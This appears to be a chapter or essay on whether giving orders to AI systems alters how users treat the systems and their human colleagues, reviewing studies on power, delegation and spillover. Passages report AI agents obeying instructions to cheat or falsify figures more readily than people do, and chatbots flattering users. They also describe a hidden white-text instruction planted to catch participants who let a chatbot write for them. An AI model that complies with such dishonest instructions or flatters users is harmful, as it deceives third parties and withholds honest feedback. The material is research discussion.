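Each of the main theories about power has implications for how users will treat an AI system. Those implications extend to how users treat people only if there is spillover, meaning that how they treat the AI changes how they treat colleagues.

| Theory | Towards the AI system | Towards people, if there is spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Kipnis's attribution chain | Users credit their own instructions and rate the system's work too low | Users assume that colleagues do little without orders |
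| Approach/inhibition theory | Users are blunter and take more risks | Users are blunter with colleagues too |
| Objectification | Users value the system for its usefulness | Users care more about what colleagues can do for them and less about the rest |

The first row is the hardest to test because a user who thinks "it only did this because I told it to" is usually right. Ana, the manager who checked her clerk's insurance claims every evening, could not tell whether the clerk would have worked without orders, whereas a chatbot user knows that the chatbot would have written nothing. The user would be wrong only to claim too much credit for the quality of the result, or to rate it lower than an onlooker who had given no orders would.

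It is not obvious how much credit a user deserves. Anthropic had a classifier list the decisions in each Claude Code session and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A lawyer who asks for a script that finds missing clauses in contracts can fairly take credit for the idea, but not for writing the code.

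She might also hide the agent's part to avoid being judged for using AI, a motive unrelated to power. EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), a conference programme, summarises a study by Paul Conway in which 402 people judged a researcher who delegated work to either a PhD student or a language model. They considered delegating to the model less moral (d = −0.78) and expected worse results from it (d = −0.85). Because people may play down AI's contribution for this reason, a study of credit-taking would have to ask them in private, with nothing at stake.

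A user's low opinion of the system's work may also have a cause other than power. In six studies in the same programme, Schulman, Bigman and Ferguson found that people expect AI to be more consistent than humans, so the same improvement or decline changed their opinion of an AI more than of a person. A user who stops trusting an agent after one bad mistake may be reasoning this way, and onlookers would too.

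Kipnis's theory also implies that how people give commands matters. Ben, the other manager, mentioned how many claims the office needed and left the rest to his clerk. People who tell an agent what they want and let it work out the details are more like Ben than Ana. If Kipnis was right, they should give the agent more credit than people who dictate every step do. Metamorphic effects should also weaken as agents take over more of the decisions.

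Approach/inhibition theory gives a simpler reason to expect bad manners, because an AI system doesn't normally punish a rude user or complain about them to their friends. But the user still depends on colleagues for goodwill and on a boss for pay, so the usual restraints should return as soon as the user deals with a person. Bluntness would carry over to people only if it became a habit strong enough to persist despite those restraints.

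It is not wrong to see an AI system as a tool if it is one. Employees view their bosses in terms of usefulness about as much as bosses view employees that way. A study that found heavy AI users viewing colleagues this way would therefore need to compare them carefully with people in the same jobs who use AI less.

### Does the user have any power over the system?

All of these predictions assume that giving orders to an AI system is a form of power, which is open to doubt. Power is usually defined as control over outcomes that matter to someone else. An AI system has no pay to lose, and if nothing matters to it, the user has no power over it in this sense, even if it obeys every order.

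The sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 theory of power and dependence strengthens the objection. It holds that A has power over B to the extent that B depends on A. B's dependence grows with how much B needs what A controls, and shrinks if B can get it elsewhere. Suppose an accountant can no longer close the monthly books without an AI agent. The accountant needs the agent, but the agent loses nothing if the accountant resigns. If anyone has power here, it is the company that runs the agent and could double the price, though that power is limited if the accountant can switch to a competitor.

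This is a good reason not to describe everyone who uses a chatbot as powerful. It is a weaker objection to Kipnis's view that powerholders change because they give orders and see others comply. Sturm and Antonakis prefer a definition of power that requires only the discretion and the means to enforce one's will, and by that definition a user who can make an agent redo a report five times has something like power. A person can also feel powerful while depending heavily on a subordinate, as many people with a good secretary do.

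Whether users feel powerful depends partly on how much the system does without asking. *Autonomy, Power and the Special Case of Scarcity* (Frank and Otterbring, 2023) reports five experiments on online shopping with 1,981 people. Participants felt less powerful when an AI assistant acted on its own, which helped explain why they were less willing to use it. In a preliminary test, 190 Americans rated how likely they would be to use an assistant that told them when a television was cheapest. They averaged 4.75 out of 7, compared with 2.56 for an assistant that would buy the television without telling them. Participants were less reluctant when popular products were selling out fast, presumably because an assistant that waits for permission may miss the chance to buy.

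A programmer who has told an agent to finish a task may feel differently from a shopper whose agent spends money without being asked. But people who direct agents don't always sound as if they are in charge. At Anthropic, agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input, and one employee complained of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". This employee sounds more like someone staffing a help desk than like one of Kipnis's supervisors, though managers of people make similar complaints.

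Dependence on AI may matter more for power between people. *The Positive Effects of Employee AI Dependence on Voice Behavior* (2025) reports two experiments and two surveys in which employees who depended more on AI felt more powerful in dealing with their bosses and were more willing to make suggestions and question established practices. The explanation, which follows Emerson, is that an employee who can get advice and feedback from an AI system needs the boss less. This kind of power is mainly freedom from someone else's power, so it resembles personal control, which Cislak and colleagues linked to less aggression.

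A manager who can have an AI agent write a report needs a junior analyst less, while the analyst still needs the salary. By Emerson's account, this gives the manager more power over the analyst, even if the manager feels no power over the agent. AI could therefore produce metamorphic effects in the ordinary way, by giving some people more power over others.

### What happens when users feel powerful?

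*Can the Internet of Things Persuade Me?* reports an experiment comparing two versions of a smart-home app, one that presented its agent as a servant and one that presented it as a companion. People who used the servant version felt more power over their devices and less threatened by the agent's attempts to influence them, and the agent persuaded them more easily. This suggests that how much power people feel over a machine is a poor guide to how much it influences them.

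*Alexa, order me a pizza!*, a series of experiments on buying food and drink, found that people were more willing to use a voice assistant for products that take little thought than for products that take a lot, particularly when they felt powerful. Both studies concern power, so they are closer to Kipnis's subject than most research on AI. But they are about persuasion and shopping, so they don't show whether commanding an AI leads people to think less of others.

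Neither result suggests that feeling powerful over a machine makes people harsh, consistent with Keijsers and Bartneck's experiment on verbal abuse of a virtual robot.

### Blaming ChatGPT, then writing to a subordinate

*How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) tested spillover more directly. The researchers recruited 200 people in the United States who supervised others at work, and had them use ChatGPT to write a public statement for a company whose toys had caused health complaints. Participants then asked ChatGPT whether the company should warn its customers if doing so might lead to 200 job losses. After its first answer to each task, they told it twice to improve. Each participant was randomly assigned to do this in one of four ways: neutrally, angrily, by blaming ChatGPT and telling it to feel ashamed, or by praising it and telling it to feel proud.

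Afterwards, everyone wrote a short email to Jamie, a fictitious subordinate who had admitted to forgetting a critical test before a product's release. Participants had to write it without AI. To catch those who pasted the task into a chatbot, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", and they discarded 19 emails that contained it. They analysed 151 emails, with these average ratings:

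| Content of the email | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Unfriendliness and hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

All three differences were statistically significant. If the two groups were about the same size, each difference was roughly 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a few minutes of using a chatbot.

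The study tests the effect of emotional tone, not power. Participants in every group gave ChatGPT orders, so giving orders cannot explain why the groups' emails differed. The study does suggest that the way people command a machine may affect how they write to a person soon afterwards. This supports the spillover that the other predictions depend on, but not Kipnis's reason for expecting it.

Bernays and colleagues had a neutral group but report only contrasts between blame and praise, so it is unclear whether blaming ChatGPT made the emails harsher or praising it made them kinder. They also excluded about a quarter of the 200 people from this analysis. If they excluded more people from one condition than another, the remaining groups may have differed from the start.

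Participants may simply have kept using the tone the researchers had just told them to use. After ten minutes of writing reproaches, similar wording would still be fresh in their minds when Jamie's email arrived. This effect could fade within the hour, or it could become permanent in someone who reproaches a chatbot every working day. An experiment with one email can't distinguish these possibilities. A disappointed reply to Jamie also isn't necessarily a bad one, since forgetting a critical test is serious.

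They also had raters who did not know the hypotheses score how much ChatGPT's answers improved, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.84 after neutral prompts, 3.53 after angry ones and 3.70 after praise. Blame, at 3.32, did not differ significantly from neutral. A user who loses their temper and gets a better answer may learn that anger works, and Kipnis thought success with strong tactics led people to repeat them. But praise worked at least as well as anger, so users did not need to be unpleasant to get better answers.

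### Asking a machine to cheat

Commanding an AI system could also make people less honest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks in which they could earn more by cheating. People asked for more cheating when they didn't have to spell out what the machine should do and could, for example, set it a general goal. A sales director might similarly tell an agent to maximise revenue without telling it to mislead customers.

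An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, adds that this happened whether people chose to delegate or had to. The effect therefore can't be due only to dishonest people preferring to delegate.

These experiments test delegation. Everyone who gave a machine instructions was commanding it, whether the instructions were vague or precise, so commanding a machine does not explain why vague instructions led to more cheating. The likelier reason is that vagueness lets people profit from dishonesty without feeling that they ordered it.

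Köbis and colleagues also compared instructions to machines with instructions to people. When participants wrote in ordinary language, they did not always ask for more cheating from machines than from human agents. This is evidence against the idea that commanding a machine reliably makes people more dishonest than commanding a person does. But machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions, and explicit prohibitions usually reduced this compliance without eliminating it.

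Cheating could therefore become more common even if nobody's character changed. Suppose ten managers each ask a human clerk to falsify a figure, and seven clerks refuse. If the same managers each ask an AI agent instead, and only two agents refuse, the number of false figures rises from three to eight.

Other research on machines and selfishness has mixed results. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation made people more cooperative in a game where group members risk losing their money unless they contribute enough to a common fund. It also cites a study by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. Dishonest people also preferred to deal with the machine, so if customers who use a chatbot are less honest than those who telephone, the chatbot may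 not be the cause. Participants in that study dealt with the machine but gave it no orders, so the study doesn't test the effect of command.

Powerholders sometimes deal with other people through AI assistants. Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2027) mention that Unilever uses AI assistants in recruitment and that Accenture uses them to handle employees' requests, such as for leave. Gratch and Fast (2022), in *The power to harm*, argue that managers can tell such assistants how to behave as well as what to do, and that this may make unethical behaviour easier. A manager who tells an agent to bargain hard over starting salaries has real power over the applicants but never has to see their faces. The argument is theoretical, but it concerns harm to people, so it doesn't depend on whether AI can suffer.

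### Assistants that agree too easily

A human clerk who refuses to falsify a figure also shows the manager that the request was wrong. An AI system that carries out every instruction without comment deprives the user of the candid feedback that made powerholders fairer in the experiment by Oc and colleagues. A system that also praises the instruction may do more damage.

Flattery and power are different causes, though they can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose a man tells a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister, the chatbot assures him he was right, and he decides not to apologise. He commanded nobody, and a flattering friend could have had the same effect. An experiment on Kipnis's theory would have to vary whether people give the chatbot orders while keeping how much it agrees with them constant. An experiment on flattery would do the reverse. A study that compares heavy users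 of a flattering chatbot with people who do not use one could not separate the two effects.

### Does contempt for machines spread to people?

Ladak and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure substratism, their term for the tendency to give AI less moral worth because it is not biological. In five preregistered studies with 2,129 people, substratism was weakly related, or unrelated, to other prejudices. We might expect a stronger link if looking down on AI and looking down on people came from the same character, or if one caused the other.

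If commanding machines made people contemptuous of machines and then of humans, we would expect the two attitudes to be more closely correlated. However, the questionnaire measures a general moral view, not how people regard a system they give orders to. A person may believe that machines have no moral worth and still be courteous to every chatbot. The result is a reason to doubt that the two kinds of contempt have a common cause, but it provides little evidence about how commanding machines affects people.

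*Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) describes a different kind of spillover. In its experiments, people saw robots and virtual assistants with strong emotional skills as more human, and could then come to see other people as less human. The machine's resemblance to a person causes this effect, so a user who takes orders from a charming robot might show it too. The finding therefore does not support Kipnis, even though it involves a lower regard for people similar to the one he described.

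### Needing colleagues less

Kipnis predicted that powerholders would want more distance from the people they command. Some engineers at Anthropic have become more distant from their colleagues, but for a different reason. Anthropic reports that they now ask Claude questions they used to ask each other. One said, "it's sad that I 'need' them less now", and added that junior people came with questions less often.

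This engineer regrets the distance, whereas Kipnis's supervisors seemed to want it. The engineer also gave orders to the AI rather than to colleagues. The distance probably arose because the AI replaced colleagues' help, but it may still have effects like those of power. Someone who no longer asks colleagues for help has fewer chances to notice how good they are, and so may underrate them.

The change does not seem to be general. Most employees who use AI frequently report no change in collaboration, according to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026). Even at Anthropic, the typical employee spends 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year ago. Growth and new kinds of staff explain part of the increase, but it is still 16 per cent among technical employees who manage nobody. People could still be asking their neighbours for help less often while spending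 more time in meetings.

A company that introduces agents gradually could test the effect of commanding AI separately from its other effects. It would decide by lottery which employees get an agent first. Half of them would direct the agent, and the other half would receive finished work from an agent that someone else had instructed. Both groups would have the same help and the same reduced need for colleagues, but only the first would give orders. If, after six months, the first group gave lower ratings than the second to identical work by a trainee they hadn't seen, that would be evidence for Kipnis. If both groups gave lower ratings than employees still waiting for an agent, the cause would be having AI rather than commanding it.

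### Harm to the user and harm to the AI

Immanuel Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong mainly because it makes people hard towards each other. The same argument could apply to AI systems that feel nothing, but only if mistreating them makes users treat other people worse. On this view, a man who swears at a program with no feelings but remains as kind to his colleagues as ever has harmed nobody. If an AI system could suffer, a polite user might harm it by giving it distressing work, without becoming a worse person. Evidence about whether users change therefore can't settle whether AI systems deserve better treatment.

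People readily judge that a device has been mistreated, even though it may be unable to suffer. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) compared reactions to aggressive and neutral behaviour towards a smart speaker, a robot and a tablet. Participants judged that the device had been mistreated in 72 per cent of the aggressive cases and 12 per cent of the neutral ones. They saw more mistreatment of the smart speaker than of the tablet, although a smart speaker is no more likely to have feelings. These judgements are evidence about the observers, and perhaps about what they would think of a colleague who shouted at a speaker.

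Knowing that a machine feels nothing also doesn't stop people from wanting to punish it. In experiments by Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, summarised in the EASP programme, participants dealt directly with an AI that had done something wrong. They preferred taking tokens from it as retribution to options meant to reform or deter it, even when they knew it would not be aware of the punishment. Because participants were responding to a wrong, and not to obedience as Kipnis's supervisors were, the experiments do not show that people devalue a machine that does as it is told. But they do weaken the argument that users are safe from such effects because they know the target is only a machine.
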